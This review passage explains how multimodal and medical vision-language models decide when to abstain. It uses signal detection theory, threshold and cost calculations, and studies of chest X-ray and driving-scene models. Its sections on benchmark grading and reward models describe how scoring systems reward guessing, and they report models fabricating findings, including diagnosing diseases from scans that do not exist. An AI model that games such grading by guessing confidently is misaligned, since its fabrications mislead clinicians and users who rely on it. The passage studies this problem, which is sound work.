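Rep2Act, a method from He and Chen, trains a model to output a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it writes anything else. A small classifier uses the model's activations to help choose the token. Models sometimes labeled a question unanswerable and then answered it, so further training makes the rest of the response follow the token.

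With Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose whether to answer or abstain on 86% of new questions from the same benchmark, up from 57%, and its accuracy on POPE hardly changed. On two benchmarks with other kinds of unanswerable question, however, the AUROC of its decisions was only 0.57 and 0.58. Rep2Act seems to have learned mainly to recognize the kinds of unanswerable question found in the first benchmark.

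Training can also make a model get questions wrong that it used to get right, and its overall accuracy may not reveal this. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on multiple-choice questions. In the unanswerable ones, the right option was missing, or the options or image didn't fit the question. The model abstained by choosing "none of the above". An existing method, CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, lowered the model's accuracy on answerable questions by 0.37 percentage points. This was the net effect of losing 62 correct answers and correcting 41 errors.

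Zhang's own method, ReFrain, from November 2026, leaves the model unchanged and works in three steps:

1. A readout of the model's scores for its first output token estimates whether the question is answerable.
2. On separate calibration questions, the program finds the strictest threshold that stays within a budget of lost correct answers, such as none or 0.5% of the answerable questions.
3. When a new question falls below that threshold, the program replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". It leaves every other answer alone.

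The results cover 5,626 answerable test items, of which the original model got 4,907 right, and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

| Method | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | | |
| ReFrain, budget of zero | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, budget of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| ReFrain, budget of 1% | 82.9% | 70 | 0 |
| Same readout, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
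| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training on abstention examples | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

The four rows that use ReFrain's readout are points on one ROC curve. Interpolating between the last two on axes of z(H) and z(F) predicts about 88% correct abstentions at 140 lost answers, almost exactly what ordinary abstention training achieved. Apart from correcting 33 errors, that training therefore did little more than a looser threshold on the readout would have done. EmbLoRA fell well below the curve.

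Replacing the readout with the model's confidence in its answer shows that the two reasons to abstain are distinct in a multimodal model. With the same 0.5% budget, confidence gave only 59.3% correct abstentions and lost 14 answers. A readout trained to predict whether the answer was right did no better, at 58.2%, although it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

The budget is a target on the calibration data, so losses on new data can exceed it. With the 1% budget, the loss on the test items was 1.24%. For a budget of zero, Zhang proves that a new group of questions about one image has at most a 1 in 184 chance of losing any correct answer, if the group resembles the calibration groups. In a final test on 228 science-diagram questions, each asked in several versions, ReFrain lost none of the model's 836 correct answers under either of the two smaller budgets. With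 the 0.5% budget, it raised correct abstentions from 22% to 66%. Ordinary abstention training reached 71% on the same test, losing four correct answers and correcting five errors, so the share of correct answers it loses varies a lot with the questions.

ReFrain can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question, and Zhang tested it only where "none of the above" was an option. It limits lost answers but not errors among the answers given, while a conformal threshold limits those errors but not lost answers.

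### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can build Chow's rule into training by using the rule's points as the reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This sets λ to zero, so even a wild guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that binary rewards often harm calibration and increase wrong answers on other kinds of problems. Its method, RLCR, has a language model state its confidence and adds a Brier score to the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence, then a model whose answer has probability p of being right does best by stating a confidence of exactly p. Its average reward is then p². Answering always earns more than abstaining, but a user can apply Chow's rule to the honest confidence afterwards. RLCR improved calibration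 substantially across several text datasets and kept accuracy high.

For multimodal models, Zhang mentions SAVOR, which adds calibration and abstention to the reward, and Reliable-V-RL, which has a grader model score responses against criteria written for each question. Zhang's comparison includes neither, so it is unknown how many correct answers each method would lose under the same conditions.

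### Do tests reward guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) criticize the tests developers use to judge their models. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but perhaps less than for a passable answer with invented details.

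Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-option questions, and both know 60 answers but have no idea about the other 40. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60, while the other guesses, gets 10 right, and scores 70. The guesser ranks higher despite giving 30 wrong answers, so a developer who trains for a high rank will favour guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This reverses Chow's rule by choosing the penalty to match the threshold. For a target of 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score whenever confidence exceeded 67%. At a target of 75%, the model that abstains still scores 60, while the model that guesses drops to −20.

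They want these targets in the mainstream benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens of tests that reward guessing. Stating the target also matters, because with a hidden penalty a developer has to guess how cautious a model should be. A model that is told the target can adapt to it, and testers can check whether it abstains appropriately at every level.

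*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to reward models, the programs that score answers during training. If these give higher scores to confident and detailed answers, a model can learn to fabricate even without a benchmark.

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker, and Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of any model's fabrication comes from grading. The MM-AQA results fit their account, since spelling out the consequences was enough to make the models abstain much more often. The results also fit He and Chen's broader suggestion that training favours answering.

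Giving a multimodal model a confidence target for answering helps only if its confidence falls when the evidence is missing. A model that is 95% confident in a hallucinated object will report it even with a target of 90%. Training with a penalty for wrong answers would punish that mistake and might teach the model to distinguish missing evidence from sufficient evidence. Stating the penalty only as an instruction can't give the model that ability. A benchmark also needs unanswerable questions to reveal this problem. If the input is enough to answer every question, a model that is right 97% of the time can score well at a 90% target without ever abstaining.

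Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, because some errors are worse than others and a long description can contain several. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask for a better photograph. Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, but that harm differs between users and applications, so Kalai and colleagues settle for explicit targets that may be somewhat arbitrary.

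## Omissions against fabrications where errors are costly

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every wrong answer, but in a hospital or a car, omissions and fabrications rarely do equal harm. If a program misses a collapsed lung, the patient may die, whereas if it reports one that isn't there, someone usually just has to look at the film again. Signal detection theory uses the harm from each kind of error to set a decision threshold.

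### The best threshold

Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm, each compared with the right answer to the same case. Given some evidence x, saying "present" has an expected cost of P(absent | x) × C_F, and saying "absent" has an expected cost of P(present | x) × C_M. "Present" is therefore the cheaper answer when

**P(present | x) / P(absent | x) > C_F/C_M**

By Bayes' rule, the left side is the base-rate odds, P(present)/P(absent), times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often present cases produce this evidence than absent ones do. Moving the base rates to the right gives

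**likelihood ratio > [P(absent)/P(present)] × [C_F/C_M]**

Call the right side β. In the equal-variance model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is d'(x − d'/2). At the threshold, x − d'/2 is c, so the best criterion is

**c = ln β / d'**

A neutral threshold is best only when β is 1. The best criterion becomes more extreme as d' shrinks, because weak evidence seldom outweighs the base rate and the costs. When the two distributions have unequal widths, this formula for c no longer holds, but the likelihood-ratio rule still does.

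A model with calibrated probabilities should say "present" when the probability exceeds C_F/(C_F + C_M), where C_F and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

### A finding in 2% of chest X-rays

Suppose a finding is present in 2% of chest X-rays and a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The odds against the finding are 49 to 1, so β is 49/20, or 2.45, and its logarithm is 0.90. These are the results for 1,000 films, of which 20 show the finding, with one false alarm as the unit of cost:

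| | d' = 1.5 | d' = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best criterion c | +0.60 | +0.36 |
| Hit rate | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.089 | 0.054 |
| Findings detected | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| False alarms | 87 | 53 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 24% |
| Total cost | 263 | 127 |

Although a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the best criterion is conservative because absent cases outnumber present ones by more than 20 to 1. At a d' of 1.5, the criterion with the lowest total loss still misses nearly half of the findings. A neutral criterion would detect 15 or 16 of them but raise 222 false alarms, for a total loss of 313. Better discrimination, meaning a higher d', reduces both misses and false alarms.

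The best threshold changes a great deal with the base rate. Here d' stays at 1.5 and a miss still costs 20 times as much:

| Base rate | Best c | Detected per 1,000 films | False alarms per 1,000 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.00 | 498 of 500 | 447 |
| 10% | −0.53 | 90 of 100 | 372 |
| 2% | +0.60 | 11 of 20 | 87 |
| 0.5% | +1.53 | 1 of 5 | 11 |

The first row is the usual balanced benchmark. If an engineer tuned the threshold there and installed the model in a clinic where 2% of films show the finding, it would detect all 20 findings but raise about 876 false alarms. The total cost would be 877, more than twice the 400 from never flagging anything. An engineer who ignored costs and maximised accuracy on the benchmark would do much less harm, with a total cost of 313, because ignoring the costs and ignoring the base rate cause errors in opposite directions.

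### Thresholds that do not travel

Cases without the disease usually differ between clinics in kind as well as in number. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested this with tuberculosis screening. Their four models score how much better an X-ray matches a description of tuberculosis than a description of its absence, and don't write text. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave a 95% hit rate on the TBX11K collection and applied it unchanged to four other sets of X-rays.

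The hit rate stayed at 95% or above in only four of the 16 tests. In two of those four, the model was OpenCLIP, a general-purpose system that flagged at least 95% of the films without tuberculosis too. MedSigLIP, a medical model from Google, missed the target on all four sets, with hit rates between 87% and 94%, and its false-alarm rate varied far more:

| Test films | Films without tuberculosis | H | F | d' | c |
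|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | Normal | 0.91 | 0.06 | 2.90 | +0.09 |
| Shenzhen | Normal | 0.87 | 0.26 | 1.80 | −0.24 |
| TBX11K validation | Half healthy, half with other illnesses | 0.92 | 0.52 | 1.37 | −0.72 |
| VinDr-CXR | Mostly no finding, some with other diseases | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.34 | −0.88 |

MedSigLIP used one threshold throughout. Much of the difference probably comes from patients with other lung diseases, who act as lures. Within the TBX11K validation set, the model's AUROC was 0.95 for distinguishing tuberculosis patients from healthy people and 0.65 for distinguishing them from people with other illnesses. On VinDr-CXR, it usually scored pneumonia films higher than tuberculosis films (AUROC 0.33). Adjusting for the base rate cannot correct that ranking. A clinic has to set its threshold on films from its own patients, including those with other diseases.

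### Five models in an emergency department

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, studied 478 patients who came to a Korean emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Five medical models wrote reports from the X-rays alone, and the researchers compared these with the radiologists' original reports. A program extracted the findings from every report, and the researchers used the CT scans to determine which findings were present. The program checked a fixed list of 15 findings, so correct rejections can be counted and free-response ROC analysis isn't needed.

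The published counts give these results for the two most common findings, lung opacity (257 patients) and pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung (202 patients):

| Reports by | Opacity: H | F | d' | c | Effusion: H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.61 | 0.15 | 1.31 | +0.38 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 1.78 | +1.06 |
| AIRead | 0.78 | 0.29 | 1.31 | −0.11 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 1.88 | +0.47 |
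| MedVersa | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.85 | +0.70 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 1.85 | +0.97 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.98 | +0.46 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 1.20 | +0.76 |
| MedGemma | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.67 | −0.39 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.25 | +0.05 |
| Lingshu | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 | +1.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +1.05 |

AIRead, a commercial model, had the best overall results. Three thoracic radiologists, who didn't know the source of each report, found unacceptable and clinically significant errors in 5.3% of their ratings of its reports, compared with 13.9% for the original radiologists' reports. But AIRead and the radiologists had the same d' on lung opacity. AIRead reported more real opacities and more false ones, as a radiologist with a looser threshold would. Its small lead in d' on effusions is well within the margin of error. AIRead discriminated better on enlarged hearts (1.88 against 1.32), but not on nodules and masses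 (0.81 against 1.06).

MedGemma detected about as many opacities as AIRead but also reported them in half of the patients who had none. Lingshu missed most opacities and effusions, and a looser threshold would not have helped much, because its d' was so low.

The comparison with the radiologists needs some caution. CT shows things that an X-ray can't, so some of the findings counted as misses could not have been seen on the X-ray by anyone. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, and they may have seen minor findings without mentioning them. A doctors' strike also increased their workload for part of the study. Two of the senior researchers hold shares in the company that makes AIRead, although a colleague with no ties to the company controlled the data and the analysis.

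Lim and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 0.3% for AIRead, but they counted a hallucination only when a report contained information that no single frontal X-ray could supply, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. They didn't count opacities that weren't there, so AIRead could have a hallucination rate close to zero and still fabricate opacities in 29% of the patients who had none.

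### Models that say yes to half, and models that say no

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight systems 1,852 yes/no questions about specific findings. The finding was present in 1,102 cases and absent in 750. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B answered "yes" only 8.4% of the time and detected 25 of the 452 findings whose location a radiologist had marked. The published totals for Mistral-Small-4-119B imply a hit rate of 0.09 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07, which give a d' of 0.15 and a c of +1.40. Qwen3-VL-32B had almost no bias overall, with a c of +0.03, but its d' was only 0.63.

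Two radiologists then answered 200 of the questions, half of them about present findings. One had a hit rate of 0.86 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14 (d' of 2.16, c of zero). The other had rates of 0.90 and 0.26 (d' of 1.92, c of −0.32). The systems that actually used the image answered "yes" to between 40% and 49% of the absent findings. The best system got 73% of the questions right, which implies a d' between 1.3 and 1.7 at those false-alarm rates. These systems were worse than the radiologists at telling present findings from absent ones, and the best of them also had a looser threshold for answering "yes".

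On a further 80 films, all showing the finding in question, LLaVA-Med scored 100% and the three radiologists scored 59% to 81%. A hospital that chose a model by this test would choose LLaVA-Med, even though it reports every disease in every patient.

### One threshold for every finding

A model's threshold can be far too loose for one disease and far too strict for another. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models about seven findings. Each finding was present in 432 cases and absent in another 432. MedGemma-4B had the best overall accuracy, 70%. The table compares its results for atelectasis and pneumothorax. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of lung tissue. In pneumothorax, air around the lung makes it collapse, which can kill within hours.

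| Model and finding | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, atelectasis | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.14 | −1.05 |
| MedGemma-4B, pneumothorax | 0.38 | 0.05 | 1.32 | +0.97 |
| Lingshu-7B, pneumothorax | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.54 | +0.33 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, pneumothorax | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pneumothorax | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

MedGemma discriminates about equally well on both findings, but its criterion differs between them by two standard deviations. Because the base rates are equal, the finding with the more costly misses should have the lower criterion, but MedGemma's criterion for that finding is the higher one. A separate threshold for each finding could correct this, whereas a single adjustment to all its answers would improve results on one finding and worsen them on the other.

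HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL denied every pneumothorax, often while correctly describing the signs of one. Kale and Bajwa argue that Qwen's answer score contains the information and that the threshold is at fault. But the score's AUROC was only 0.59, and HuatuoGPT's was 0.64. If the scores for positive and negative cases have equal variances, the best possible thresholds would raise accuracy from 50% to about 56% for Qwen and 60% for HuatuoGPT. At a 2% base rate, with misses weighted 20 times as heavily as false alarms, a model with Qwen's evidence does best by flagging almost nothing, as Qwen does.

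On the same films, readouts of the models' activations did no better than the answer scores, with an AUROC of 0.55 for Qwen and 0.61 for HuatuoGPT. They reached 0.72 and 0.75 on a second set, SIIM-ACR, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. That suggests the models encode some useful information, but still less than Lingshu (0.85) or MedGemma (0.89). Some of the signal may come from chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. When the researchers excluded positive films with a drain from the first set, the AUROC of Lingshu's readout fell from 0.79 to 0.60.

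Lingshu's results also depend on how it is used. It detected two thirds of the pneumothoraces when asked about them directly, but when it wrote reports in the emergency-department study, it mentioned none of the nine present. The two tests used different films and possibly different versions of the model, but the gap is consistent with the stricter threshold that models seem to apply in captions.

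### Costs hidden in a metric

The measure used to select a system determines how heavily omissions and fabrications count, even if the developer never chooses those weights. In *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models write 32 reports for each X-ray. They used the share of reports that mentioned a finding as evidence for it, with a threshold for the number of mentions required. They chose thresholds to maximise either micro-F1, which pools all findings, or macro-F1, which averages over 14 findings and so gives a rare one as much weight as a common one.

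The two objectives led to different decisions from the same sampled reports. On the IU-Xray collection, choosing the threshold for macro-F1 instead of micro-F1 raised macro-F1 by 0.04 and lowered micro-F1 by 0.14. In a second experiment, the program estimated a probability for each finding. Letting it decide each finding separately to suit macro-F1, instead of choosing one of the sampled reports, raised the number of findings from about one per film to almost ten. Only 3% to 9% of the added findings were correct. Some probability thresholds were below one in a hundred million, so the program was reporting findings on practically no evidence.

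Another model then turned the chosen findings into reports. In one setting on MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection, this rewriting removed 488 false findings but also 215 true ones, and micro-F1 rose slightly. On these counts, the rewriting reduces total harm only if a miss is less than 488/215, or about 2.3, times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, losing the 215 true findings does as much harm as 4,300 false alarms, while the rewriting removed only 488.

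*RadRef*, a metric for judging reports without a reference report, is meant to account for clinical importance. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) have a model estimate the probability of each finding from the X-ray, then compare the report with those estimates. The findings most relevant to the patient's complaint get up to 100 times the weight of the least relevant ones. But a report earns credit for saying a finding is present only if its probability is above 75%, and for saying it is absent only if its probability is below 25%. Not mentioning a finding always scores zero.

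The weights can't change that 75% threshold, because they multiply gains and losses alike. If a pneumothorax has a probability of 60%, a draft that mentions it scores worse on average than one that doesn't, however important the finding is. If omitting the finding is 20 times as bad as fabricating it, the draft should mention it at any probability above 5%. This matters because the researchers suggest using the metric to choose between drafts. To lower the threshold for a dangerous finding, the metric would have to penalise omitting it more heavily than fabricating it.

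Even experts disagree about which errors a report contains. In a study by Schwartz and colleagues, two radiologists marked omissions and false findings in 200 reports. When one radiologist counted more omissions in one computer-written report than in another, the second radiologist's counts ranked the two reports the same way about 63% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. For false findings, they agreed 58% or 71% of the time, depending on whose counts served as the standard.

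### Driving in poor visibility

In a car, the omission that matters is usually a person or a sign on the road. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, measured omissions and fabrications separately on street scenes that they had blurred, darkened or partly covered. Their fabrication measure is the share of the object types mentioned that were not in the scene. Their critical omission rate is the share of scenes in which the model left out at least one type of safety-critical object, such as pedestrians, cyclists or traffic signs. The results for Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model, were:

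| Images | Mentioned types that were invented | Scenes with a critical omission |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12% | 72% |
| Severe low light | 15% | 70% |
| Severe motion blur | 17% | 86% |
| Severe occlusion | 9% | 78% |

Severe blur increased both omissions and fabrications, which suggests worse discrimination. Covering a quarter of the image with a black rectangle reduced fabrications and increased omissions. A stricter threshold would have the same effect, but a simpler explanation is that objects behind the rectangle still counted as present, even though no model could have seen them.

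d' can't be calculated because the fabrication measure, like CHAIR, divides by the number of objects the model mentioned. The omission measure gives a missed traffic sign the same weight as a missed pedestrian. Cheng and Li also tested CLIP and SigLIP, which select a fixed number of objects from a list. These two models had omission rates of 94% and 92% on clear images, which may partly reflect how few objects they selected.

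The researchers also asked the models whether it was safe to proceed. They scored Qwen2-VL as wrong on 98% to 100% of the scenes, but they counted every unclear reply as an error, and at most 22% of its replies contained a clear decision. A car that gets an unclear reply can slow down, which is much safer than acting on a wrong "yes". They also counted a needless stop as the same mistake as driving into a crossing.

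False alarms are also dangerous on the road, because they can make a car brake suddenly in front of another. A system that checks for pedestrians ten times a second makes 36,000 judgments an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand produces 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring the pedestrian to appear in several frames in a row would remove brief false alarms but delay warnings about real pedestrians.

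### Who sets the costs, and how people change them

Developers set a threshold by default whenever they ship a model that picks the likelier word. Anyone with a system's hit and false-alarm rates can work out what costs would justify its behaviour, by solving the formula for the cost ratio:

**C_F/C_M = e^(c × d') × P(present)/P(absent)**

For lung opacity in the emergency department, AIRead's threshold is right if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The radiologists' threshold is right if a false alarm is almost twice as bad as a miss. That ratio depends on how common opacities are, and more than half of these patients had one. If the radiologists were used to seeing an opacity in one film out of five, the same threshold would imply that a miss is about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

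Patients, hospitals and insurers won't agree on the right ratio, since the patient suffers most from a miss and the others pay for many of the follow-up scans. A developer can't settle this for everyone, so it makes more sense to have the developer provide scores and an ROC curve for each finding and let the hospital choose the thresholds openly, with clinicians and patients involved.

The harm from errors also depends on how people respond to the system. When most warnings are false, people start to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. In the example with a d' of 1.5, the best threshold produces 98 flags per 1,000 films, 11 of them right. If the radiologist has the patience to check only 60 flags and picks them without knowing which are real, about seven real findings get attention. A stricter threshold would produce only 60 flags, nine of them right, and the radiologist would check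 them all. The original calculation assumed that every false alarm does the same harm, but each one also makes people less likely to respond to the next real alarm. Zhou's system warned about three quarters of the workers at a safe distance from an excavator, and people would probably soon ignore such a system.

A miss does more harm when people rely on the system. Suppose a radiologist reads every film independently and catches three quarters of the findings that the model misses. The expected harm from a miss by the model then falls from 20 to 5, and the best criterion rises to +1.52. The model flags about four of the 20 findings, with 11 false alarms, and the radiologist and the model together miss about four. If the radiologist comes to trust the model and stops looking at unflagged films, they will together miss almost 16, and the same threshold will be badly wrong. A hospital that sets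 a strict threshold because people are checking must therefore make sure they keep checking.

### When to hand the case to a person

Referral adds a third option with its own cost, C_R. If p is the probability that the finding is present, reporting it costs (1 − p) × C_F on average and ruling it out costs p × C_M. If the person who takes over makes no mistakes, referral is the cheapest option when

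**C_R/C_M < p < 1 − C_R/C_F**

This is Chow's rule with a different penalty for each error. Suppose that the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 20 for a miss and 0.5 for a referral. The model should then refer any film with a probability of the finding between 2.5% and 50%. With a d' of 1.5 and the finding in 2% of films, it would refer about 193 films in 1,000, including 14 of the 20 with the finding. Referral would reduce the total penalty for those 1,000 films from 263 to about 207. If the penalty for a referral were as large as for a false alarm, referral would never be worthwhile.

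If the radiologist missed a quarter of the findings in the referred films, the total would rise to about 276, which is worse than letting the model decide alone. A quarter is not an extreme assumption, since the radiologists in the emergency department failed to report 39% of the opacities visible on CT.

Referral also depends on the model being unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and medical models often aren't. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average confidence in its pneumothorax answers was 98%, but half of them were wrong. In the tuberculosis study, the area under MedSigLIP's risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.02 with healthy controls to 0.45 with controls who had other illnesses. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that deferring the least confident cases has the same weakness as the diagnosis itself. It works worst for patients with other illnesses, who are common in real clinics.

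A hospital can instead decide in advance which questions go to a person. If a model's d' for pneumothorax is close to zero on local films, every question about it should go to a radiologist, however confident the model is. The same model might still be useful for detecting enlarged hearts. Requests with a missing scan or the wrong patient's scan should go back to whoever sent them, especially since Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose diseases from scans that did not exist.

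An automated car travelling at speed often has no time to refer a decision to a human. It can instead slow down until the evidence improves, which adds a few seconds to the trip and reduces the harm if the model is wrong.
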